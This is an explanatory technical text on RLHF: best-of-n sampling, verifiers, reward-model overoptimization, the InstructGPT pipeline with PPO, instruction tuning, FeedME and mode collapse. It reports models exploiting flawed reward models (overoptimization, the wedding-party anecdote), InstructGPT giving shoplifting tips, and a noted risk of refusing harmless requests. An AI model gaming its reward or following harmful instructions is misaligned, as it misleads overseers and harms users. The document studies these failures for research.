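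| n | A | B | C | D | Average reward | Actual KL in nats | log n − (n − 1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.215 | 0.416 | 0.344 | 2.08 | 0.587 | 0.636 |
| 16 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.182 | 0.815 | 2.81 | 1.677 | 1.835 |
| 64 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 3.00 | 2.293 | 3.175 |

Four draws already double the average reward, and the next 60 add less than one point.

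### Why the KL formula is an upper bound

The last column uses Stiennon and colleagues' formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n. For best-of-4, the formula gives 0.636 nats, but the actual value is 0.587. Many later papers treat the formula as exact.

The formula comes from imagining so many possible answers that no two draws ever coincide. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of draws with a lower reward. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n returns:

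KL = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u)

For the highest of n draws, the average of log u is −1/n, which gives log n − (n − 1)/n.

In the toy example, the same answer can be drawn more than once. Suppose D were instead a thousand slightly different answers with slightly different rewards. Best-of-n would favour D over the other answers and the better versions of D over the worse ones, and both shifts would add to the KL divergence. When D is a single answer, only the first shift is possible, but the formula still includes both. Merging answers never increases the KL divergence, so the formula gives an upper bound.

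The error can become very large because the formula's value keeps growing with n, while the true KL divergence is bounded. In the toy example, the divergence can never exceed log 10, or 2.30 nats, which is its value when the model always answers D. Beirami and colleagues give an even simpler case with two equally likely answers, where the true value stays below log 2, or 0.69 nats.

They also show that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 64 and a δ of one in a billion, that is less than 0.00001 nats. The formula is nearly exact for paragraph-long answers like WebGPT's, because each individual answer is so unlikely. It is unreliable for prompts with a few short answers, or when the model gives one answer most of the time.

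By this formula, WebGPT's best-of-64 answers were at most 3.2 nats from the behaviour-cloned model, compared with about 12 for the PPO model that did worse.

The same reasoning gives the win rate, which is the probability that the chosen answer beats a fresh draw from the reference model. Without ties, each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of the time. For n = 64 that is 98.5%, but WebGPT's labelers preferred the chosen answer only 68% of the time. The 98.5% is the win rate when answers are judged by the reward model's scores, and labelers often disagreed with those scores. They also disagreed with one another, so even a much better reward model would have fallen well short of 98.5%.

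### A verifier for maths problems

Two months before WebGPT, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied best-of-n to school mathematics in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). A solution's final number is either right or wrong, so they did not write a reward by hand or collect preferences. Their dataset, GSM8K, has 8,500 word problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.

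"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on written solutions, had it generate 100 solutions to each training problem, and marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. A second model, the verifier, learned from these labels to predict whether a solution was correct. For each new problem, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier rated highest. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. The verifier didn't help when the training set was small.

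Rejection sampling needs varied samples. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned their solution-writing model for only two passes over the data. More training kept improving the model's single best guess but lowered the chance that at least one of 100 guesses was right, because the guesses became too alike. This supports the idea that PPO hurt the combined method in WebGPT by making the samples less varied.

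Accuracy rose with the number of solutions up to about 400 and then fell. The researchers suggest that a larger search is more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. They got better results by taking a vote on the final answer among several of the highest-rated solutions, since a wrong answer then needs more than one highly rated solution to win. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 solutions, and among about the top 30 of 3,200.

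### Measuring overoptimization

WebGPT's researchers also had to decide how many answers to sample. Estimating the quality of best-of-64 directly takes 64 new answers each time. They instead drew one larger pool, sorted it by reward and calculated how often each answer would have the highest reward in a random group of n. For example, a pool of four answers contains six possible pairs. The answer with the lowest reward is never the better of a pair, and the next three, in order of increasing reward, are the better answer in one, two and three pairs. The estimate for best-of-2 therefore weights the quality of the four answers by 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

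The researchers estimated answer quality with a second reward model trained on separate data, because the first model has probably overrated any answer chosen for its high score. These estimates predicted human preference well up to n = 64. The researchers expected them to become too optimistic for much larger n, because selection would eventually favor answers that both models overrate.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores.

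The gold score rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller model kept rising. Two simple curves fit the gold scores as functions of d, the square root of the KL divergence, with the starting policy's score set to zero.

| Method | Gold score | d at the peak | d where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − β·d) | α/(2β) | α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β·log d) | e^(α/β − 1) | e^(α/β) |

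The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. Its gain would disappear at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. Because the KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, severe overoptimization takes a very large number of samples. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, and without a penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

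Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000 and found that it predicted the new results well. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, led to less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

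Part of the shortfall comes from noise. If a reward model's score were the true quality plus random error of equal variance, about half of any gain in the score would be a gain in true quality. Such noise would slow the rise of the gold score but not make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may score length highly even where extra length no longer helps.

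These experiments don't show that best-of-n is generally better than PPO. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to reach a given gold score, but it peaked at a higher score than best-of-n. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, since a policy can change a lot in ways unrelated to quality. WebGPT's own conditions better explain its result, especially the chance to browse 64 times and a reward model trained on few PPO answers.

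In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty was less useful than its role in earlier work suggests. When they varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the policy stop sooner, which ending training early would also have done. They warn that this result could depend on their settings.

Their gold standard was also a model, similar in design to the ones it trained, so the experiments leave out the errors people make when judging answers, such as picking one that only looks right. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same form of reinforcement learning curve to DPO and related methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. It uses GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score.

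### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) show in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* which policy achieves the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. This optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(c·u), where u is the answer's rank and the constant c depends on the allowed divergence. Best-of-n multiplies it by n·uⁿ⁻¹, which has a similar effect. At the same KL divergence, the win rates differ most at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal policy about 67.6%. The proof assumes that ties never occur, which is reasonable for long answers.

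However, best-of-n does not achieve the highest average reward for a given KL divergence, because it uses only the order of the rewards. It treats D the same whether D is slightly better than C or a hundred times better. For the toy prompt, the optimum of the KL-penalised reward at β = 1 has an average reward of 2.08 and a KL divergence of 0.536 nats. Best-of-4 needs 0.587 nats for almost the same average.

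The gap can be wider. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three answers, where the best has a probability of 0.05 and five times the reward of the next. In this example, best-of-n stays well short of the best possible trade-off until n reaches about 50. The paper proposes picking one of the n samples at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the sample's reward. A small λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one gives the reference model. For a fixed λ, the KL divergence between this method and the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

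Gui and colleagues' result also assumes that the system ranks answers by their true quality. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, consider a reward model that makes mistakes. They were responding to Huang and colleagues, who found best-of-n suboptimal in this situation and recommended a more complicated method that penalises unlikely answers. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, however, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better than that method or matched it with fewer samples.

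Sriraman and Block attribute the conflict to how the earlier analysis measured the reward model's error, which was the squared difference between its scores and the true rewards. Doubling every score changes that error but not the answer best-of-n picks. They instead measure how often the reward model ranks two typical answers in the wrong order, and they judge the result by win rate rather than average reward. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal.

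Both results can be true because a count of wrong orderings gives swapping two good answers the same weight as swapping an excellent answer with a terrible one. A reward model can therefore do well on this count and still allow a low average reward. Win rate is the natural measure for WebGPT, whose data consists of comparisons. It is less suitable where a rare terrible answer would do serious harm.

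Under either measure, setting n too high still leads to overoptimization. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that penalises answers that are too unlikely under the reference model, and prove that its guaranteed win rate does not decline as n grows.

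## InstructGPT and the three-step recipe

OpenAI left reinforcement learning out of its main WebGPT models but used it in InstructGPT, a project from the same period with a much wider task. Ouyang and colleagues wanted GPT-3 to follow whatever instructions OpenAI's customers gave it, from requests for stories to questions about code. They applied the three steps of the earlier summarization work (SFT, a reward model and PPO) to all of these tasks at once.

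### Explicit and implicit intent

The researchers said they wanted a model that acts in accordance with the user's intention. Some of that intention is explicit, such as an instruction to write a story about a wise frog. The rest is implicit, since the user also wants the model to stay truthful and avoid biased, toxic or otherwise harmful text. The researchers summarized these goals as being helpful, honest and harmless. Honesty was hard to measure because it depends on whether a model's output matches its beliefs, which nobody could read from the network, so they measured truthfulness instead.

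Many prompts contained no instruction. A customer might give two example stories and leave space for a third, or type the opening of a story and expect the model to continue it. Labelers had to infer what the customer wanted, and they skipped prompts that were too unclear. The models therefore learned from the labelers' guesses about what customers wanted.

The parts of intent can also conflict, for instance when a user asks for help with something harmful. The researchers told labelers to put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

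### The labelers and the prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The researchers screened candidates by checking how closely their judgements of sensitive text and their rankings of answers matched the researchers' own. The researchers also graded answers that candidates wrote to sensitive prompts, and asked which topics and cultural groups candidates felt able to judge. The pass marks were roughly 75% agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written answers.

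Customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so labelers wrote the first prompts themselves. OpenAI used these prompts to train an early model on demonstrations alone, then collected the prompts customers sent to that model through a test page. The researchers took at most about 200 prompts from each customer and removed personal information from the training prompts. No customer's prompts were in both the training and test sets. About 46% of the customer prompts asked for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas. At least 96% of the data was in English.

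| Step | Training prompts | Written by labelers | From customers | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | One answer per prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers per prompt |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

### Step 1: demonstrations

The SFT data is less varied than its size suggests. Labelers often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers turned each set into several training prompts by varying which examples they included. Most answers were also short, and those written for labelers' own prompts had a median length of 18 tokens.

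The researchers trained GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters for 16 passes over this data. As in WebGPT, the results kept improving with longer training even after the loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise, so the researchers used the reward model to choose the final SFT models. The supervised baseline therefore also benefited a little from the comparisons.

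PPO started from a slightly different SFT model, trained for only two passes over the data. The researchers mixed in 10% pretraining text because they had found it helped the later PPO training.

### Step 2: rankings

A ranking yields many comparisons. If a labeler ranks four answers, with D above C, C above B and B above A, the reward model can learn from six pairs. Nine answers give 36 pairs, so the 33,207 prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped the ties.

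These pairs overlap, so when the researchers shuffled them all together, the same answer appeared in up to eight updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They instead processed all the pairs for a prompt together and averaged their losses. With the toy rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the six pairs have an average Bradley-Terry loss of 0.21. This method also takes less compute, because the model processes each of the nine answers once instead of two answers for each of 36 pairs.

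All three policy sizes used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter version could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and it would have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. Since only differences between rewards matter, the researchers shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

### Step 3: how PPO works

In the final step, the policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO to make several updates from each batch of samples. Older policy-gradient methods discard each batch after one update, which is wasteful, but reusing it often changes the policy so much that it gets worse. TRPO, the older algorithm that Christiano and colleagues had used for their robots, prevents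 this with a strict limit on the KL divergence of each update, but it is complicated to run.

PPO needs two quantities for each sampled answer. The advantage measures how much better the answer did than expected:

advantage = R(x, y) − V(x)

R is the penalised reward, and V is the value function, a second network that learns to predict the reward. The probability ratio measures how far the policy has moved since it wrote the answer:

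ρ = π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

It starts at 1 for every answer. PPO then maximises the average over the batch of

min(ρ · advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · advantage)

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2, so the limits were 0.8 and 1.2.

In the toy prompt, answers A, B, C and D again have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose the model draws 1,000 answers in exactly these proportions and the value function correctly predicts an average reward of 1.0. The policy hasn't yet moved from the reference model, so the KL penalty is zero and the advantages are −1, 0, 1 and 2. The policy here is four adjustable numbers, which a standard formula (the softmax) turns into probabilities. Each step moves these numbers in the direction that raises the objective fastest, by 0.5 times the slope.

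| Answer | Advantage | Old probability | After one step | Ratio | After two steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0.400 | 0.341 | 0.85 | 0.290 | 0.73 |
| B | 0 | 0.300 | 0.313 | 1.04 | 0.316 | 1.05 |
| C | 1 | 0.200 | 0.230 | 1.15 | 0.262 | 1.31 |
| D | 2 | 0.100 | 0.115 | 1.15 | 0.132 | 1.32 |

The average reward rises from 1.00 to 1.12 and then to 1.24. B gains a little probability even though its advantage is zero, because A loses more than C and D together gain.

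After the second step, the ratios of C and D are above 1.2 and that of A is below 0.8. Raising D's probability further no longer increases the objective, which caps its ratio at 1.2. A third step on this batch would therefore change nothing. The model has to draw new answers, the ratios go back to 1, and the value function learns to predict about 1.24.

The second step still took D's ratio to 1.32. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that clipping limits the incentive to move but doesn't bound the ratio or the KL divergence. A large enough step can take the ratio well past the clipping limit.

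The minimum in the formula lets PPO correct a bad update. Suppose training on other prompts halves D's probability, making its ratio 0.5. The clipped term would be 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which has no gradient and so would not correct the mistake. The unclipped term is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, and because it is smaller, PPO uses it and raises D's probability again.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty limits this accumulated change by penalizing divergence from the SFT model throughout training.

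In a real language model, PPO works on individual tokens. Lambert describes RLHF as a one-step problem, where the model gets a prompt, writes one answer and receives one score. That score doesn't show which parts of the answer were good. The value function helps by predicting the final reward from the prompt and the answer so far. If its prediction rises from 1.0 to 1.6 when the model adds a token, the simplest estimate of that token's advantage is 0.6.

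Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. With ε = 0.2, PPO averaged 0.82. The best version with a KL penalty in place of clipping got 0.74, and the version with neither got −0.39, largely because it failed badly on one task. The evidence from 49 Atari games is more mixed. PPO had the best average reward over all of training in 30 games, but ACER, an older and more complicated algorithm, had the best reward at the end of training in 28.

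For InstructGPT, the researchers sampled 256,000 answers in batches of 512. They split each batch into eight groups, made one update on each group and then discarded the batch. The ratio is therefore 1 for the first group, so clipping can only affect the other seven. The KL coefficient β was 0.02. The value function had 6 billion parameters and started as a copy of the reward model.

### The alignment tax and the pretraining mix

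PPO made the models worse at several standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax, meaning ability lost in making a model do what people want. They worried that developers would avoid a method with a high tax and use more capable but less aligned models.

Their remedy was a variant called PPO-ptx, which continues ordinary next-token training on pretraining text alongside PPO. It maximises

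average of [r(x, y) − β · log (π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ · average of log π(pretraining text)

The first average is the usual penalised reward. The second, weighted by γ = 27.8, rewards the policy for predicting the kind of text GPT-3 learned from. The researchers used eight pretraining examples for every sampled answer, which doubled the training time. "InstructGPT" normally refers to the models trained this way.

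The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on four tests, with no worked examples in the prompt. In SQuADv2 and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage, and in HellaSwag it picks the most sensible continuation of a description.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
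| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Mixing in pretraining data recovered most of the performance lost on SQuADv2 and translation, and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It recovered little on DROP, where SFT alone had also scored far below GPT-3, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause of the alignment tax. With worked examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and came within two points on DROP. Some scores also rose, such as on RTE, which tests whether one statement follows from another. The PPO model got 70% and GPT-3 got 56%.

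A stronger KL penalty also holds the policy near its starting point. The researchers tried this on the smallest model, measuring the distance from GPT-3 itself. Even with β at 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, the model didn't fully recover on SQuADv2 and DROP, and its reward fell sharply. The penalty only affects the policy's answers to customers' prompts, which may seldom use the abilities that the tests measure, while the pretraining text covers a much wider range.

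### Results

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85 ± 3% of the time.

Part of that gap comes from prompting, because GPT-3 does better when its prompt begins with examples of the desired behaviour. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prefix of this kind, and the reward model was used to choose between their attempts. InstructGPT beat the prefixed GPT-3 71 ± 4% of the time. The prompts also favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3.

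Labelers also checked for invented content in closed tasks, such as summaries, where answers should use only information from the supplied text. They found it in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's, with all three model sizes combined.

InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. When it was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its answer listed theories as if the premise were true. When it was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, its answer began with a claim that nobody could predict the result accurately. The researchers suspected that the hedging in the second answer came from the labelers, whose instructions encouraged them to reward humility about what is known. The reward model may have learned to favour hedging as a result.

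### What SFT achieved and what PPO added

SFT produced a large part of the improvement. When the researchers compared every model with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, plain GPT-3 did worst, GPT-3 with the prefix did better, and SFT beat both. InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73 ± 2% of the time. Adding the pretraining mix made little difference to labelers' preferences.

As in the summarization work, this 73% doesn't isolate the effect of PPO, because the PPO models also learned from the labelers' rankings, which the SFT model used only indirectly.

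The two methods had different effects on truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, automatic scoring gave these results for the largest models.

| | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 28% | 52% | 76% | 71% |
| True and informative answers | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |

The SFT model gave many more true answers than GPT-3, but almost all of the gain came from answers that contained little information. PPO increased both measures. However, according to the paper's acknowledgements, the automatic scoring overstated the PPO models' gains. Human evaluation found a small but significant improvement. The smallest PPO-ptx model was slightly less truthful than GPT-3 of the same size.

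InstructGPT's toxicity depended on its instructions. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request it was about as toxic as GPT-3, and when asked to be as biased and offensive as possible it was more toxic. The SFT model was the least toxic, but labelers liked its continuations least, perhaps because they were very short or degenerate. On two tests of social bias, InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3.

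PPO used much more compute than SFT, though both used little compared with pretraining. The unit of compute here is the petaflop/s-day, a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Training of a 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| SFT | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO-ptx | 60 | 1.6% |

The researchers give no separate compute figure for the reward model, but it had 6 billion parameters and was trained for a single pass over its data, so it must have needed much less compute than PPO. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on this kind of training was more cost-effective than building larger models.

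### Instruction tuning on public datasets

A rival approach, which became known as instruction tuning, also used SFT but needed no new demonstrations or comparisons. Researchers already had hundreds of public datasets, with correct answers, for tasks such as translation and classifying reviews. If they rewrote these as instructions and fine-tuned a model on them, the model might learn to follow instructions in general.

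Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tested the idea at Google with a 137-billion-parameter model called FLAN. They grouped 62 datasets into 12 types of task and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. To test one type of task, they trained a model on the others. With the best template for each dataset, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples in its prompt.

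Models trained on the same data without instructions, or with only the dataset's name, did much worse on new tasks. Training on more types of task also improved results. But instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks. It also helped little when the task was already to continue a text, improving results on only three of seven such datasets.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) used a similar method to train T0, a model with 11 billion parameters. The team asked the research community for prompts, and 36 people wrote about 2,000. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from types of task it had not trained on, despite being about 16 times smaller. Training with more prompts for each dataset also made the model less sensitive to the wording of a request.

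Ouyang and colleagues compared this approach with their own by fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. Labelers rated both models above plain GPT-3 and about level with GPT-3 plus the prefix. The FLAN model won only 30% of comparisons with the SFT model and 22% with InstructGPT. The T0 model won 27% and 21%. About 13,000 prompts with answers from labelers were more useful for this purpose than about a million public examples.

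The researchers suggest two reasons. Public datasets mostly cover tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, but those made up only about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Public datasets may also lack the variety of real requests.

This comparison favored OpenAI's SFT model, which had trained on the same kind of prompt, with answers from the same labelers who judged the outputs. The test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI used its reward model to choose which versions of the FLAN and T0 models to compare. The result supports matching training data to a model's intended use, but it doesn't show that public datasets are poor training data for the tasks they cover. The researchers expected the most broadly capable model to use both kinds of data.

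### Whose preferences the models learned

Ouyang and colleagues list several groups whose preferences shaped the result, and don't claim to have aligned GPT-3 with human values in general. The labelers, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, wrote the demonstrations and ranked the outputs. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and decided hard cases. OpenAI's customers supplied the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI picked these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards those employees' networks.

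A second group of labelers, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did, so the models didn't just learn the training labelers' tastes. The researchers also split the training labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose data they had seen. But the second group came from the same two hiring companies, so this is weak evidence of how other people would judge the models.

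Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and to save money the researchers had most comparisons judged by only one labeler. The reward model therefore learned something like an average of the labelers' opinions. The researchers point out that an average may be the wrong target, for example when a text affects a minority group whose members' views should perhaps count for more.

The decision to put helpfulness first also affected how the models behaved. When asked how to shoplift without getting caught, GPT-3 replied with a list of similar questions, as base models often do, while InstructGPT offered practical tips. The researchers call this readiness to follow harmful instructions perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. They planned to train later models to refuse some requests, but warned that those models might also refuse harmless ones.

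### Alternatives to PPO

In their discussion, the researchers suggest that other algorithms might make even better use of their data than PPO, and name two that are close to rejection sampling.

One is expert iteration, which game-playing programs had used. The system searches for better moves than the model would usually choose, trains the model to imitate them, and repeats the process with the improved model. With a language model, the search could consist of drawing several answers and picking the one with the highest reward. Expert iteration would then be repeated rounds of rejection sampling fine-tuning.

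The other is behaviour cloning on part of the comparison data. The simplest version would keep the top-ranked answer to each prompt and add it to the SFT data. This would have added 33,207 examples, more than twice the number of labelers' demonstrations, with no further labeling. But the best of four to nine model-written answers can still be poor, and this method discards how the other answers ranked. It would still have been a useful baseline for PPO, since both methods would have learned from the same rankings.

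The InstructGPT paper also suggests changing the objective or the feedback. Training could maximise the reward while limiting the number of harmful answers, instead of combining everything into one score. Labelers could edit a model's answers or write criticisms of them, and either would provide more information than a ranking.

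## The models OpenAI served, from filtered fine-tuning to ChatGPT

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, through which customers' programs use its models. But OpenAI had trained the models it served under that name without PPO, the last of the three published steps. It had fine-tuned them on human demonstrations and on the model answers that labelers rated highest. OpenAI later said that the first model in the series trained with PPO came out in November 2022, a few days before ChatGPT.

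### The model index

OpenAI gave this account in "Model index for researchers", a web page from late 2022 that it has since taken down. An archived copy exists, and several people described the page while it was still up. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes both training methods and refers readers to the index for details. A comment under the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) describes the same two methods.

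| Model | Family | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 | None |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | None |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | PPO against a reward model |

FeedME was OpenAI's name for SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. GPT-3.5, also a new name to the public, covers a series trained on a mixture of text and code. Until the index appeared, customers did not know that text-davinci-002 had a newer base model than text-davinci-001. Anyone who compared text-davinci-002 with the original davinci to see the effect of fine-tuning was therefore also seeing the effect of a different base model.

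### A labeler as the filter

FeedME is rejection sampling fine-tuning with a person in place of the reward model. Like a program that checks each answer, labelers can reject a whole batch. If a(y | x) is the probability that a labeler gives answer y a 7, the kept answers follow the distribution

q(y | x) is proportional to π(y | x) · a(y | x)

Suppose labelers give a 7 to the toy answer B 10% of the time, to C 40%, to D 80%, and never to A. If developers kept only the answers rated 7, then 1,000 draws from the base model would leave 30 Bs, 80 Cs and 80 Ds. A model that matched the distribution of these 190 answers would have an average reward of 2.26, up from 1.0. If developers sampled from that model and filtered again, the kept answers would be 3% B, 32% C and 65% D. Further rounds would move nearly all the probability to D.

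This depends on labelers giving D a 7 more often than C. If they gave both a 7 every time, C would stay twice as common as D, as it is in the base model, however many rounds the developers ran. The filter can't teach a model to prefer one top-rated answer to another. It also discards answers rated 6 along with those rated 1, whereas PPO would learn from the difference.

On the other hand, the policy has no reward model to exploit, because a person has read every answer that gets through. This takes a lot of labelers' time, and later developers mostly used automated filters. Labelers' mistakes also still get through, so if labelers like confident answers too much, the kept answers will be too confident.

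Jan Leike said the samples in OpenAI's version came from a mix of previously trained models, probably with very few from base models. FeedME therefore partly trained one model to imitate others. OpenAI did not specify how it had trained those others. Some may have been trained with PPO, in which case text-davinci-002 would have picked up some of PPO's effects by imitating them.

Researchers also disagree about what to call the method. Some call it reinforcement learning when developers repeat the cycle, because the model produces answers, receives scores and moves towards the high-scoring ones. Others reserve the term for methods that work out which steps in an answer earned the reward. So "RLHF" can mean either PPO against a reward model or any training on human ratings, which added to the confusion over what OpenAI had done.

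### A correction about mode collapse

In its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI presented RLHF as the core technique and said that "these InstructGPT models" were the new default. In a footnote, it added that the deployed versions were trained on the same human feedback data but with a "similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe in a later publication. InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022) followed the main text and described the new default as GPT-3 fine-tuned with RLHF.

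The most widely read result of this misunderstanding was *Mysteries of mode collapse* (November 2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture. Its author, who writes under the name Janus, had noticed that the outputs of text-davinci-002 varied very little, which researchers call mode collapse. Janus blamed RLHF, and the post's original title ended in "due to RLHF".

text-davinci-002 almost always responded to "are bugs real?" with the statement that there is no one answer, often giving its chosen token a probability above 99%. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, did not restore variety. The output changed little at 1.4 and soon turned into nonsense at 1.9. When Janus rewrote part of the answer and let the model continue, the text usually returned to nearly the same ending.

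Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97. The original davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Entropy puts a number on such differences:

H = −Σ p · log p

Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, which for 101 integers gives log 101, or 4.62 nats. A model that gave one number a probability of 70% and split the rest equally among the others would have an entropy of 1.99 nats. In Janus' tests, text-davinci-002 gave its most likely number a probability of about 10% to 70%, depending on the prompt. The probabilities were much more even when the prompt imitated a Python programming session.

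Janus then heard from several people that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, found the footnote, changed the title and added a correction at the top. By then Janus had spent several months discussing the behaviour with dozens of people as an effect of RLHF, and nobody had objected. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus left the observations unchanged and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" for RLHF.

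Even with the correction, RLHF remains a possible cause of narrow outputs. The post includes an anecdote from Paul Christiano about an OpenAI model that researchers had accidentally overoptimized for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, its text ended up describing a wedding party, usually after a plausible transition. This anecdote and the overoptimized Reddit summaries of 2020 suggest that reinforcement learning can narrow a model's outputs, and the evidence from text-davinci-002 indicates that SFT on filtered samples can too.

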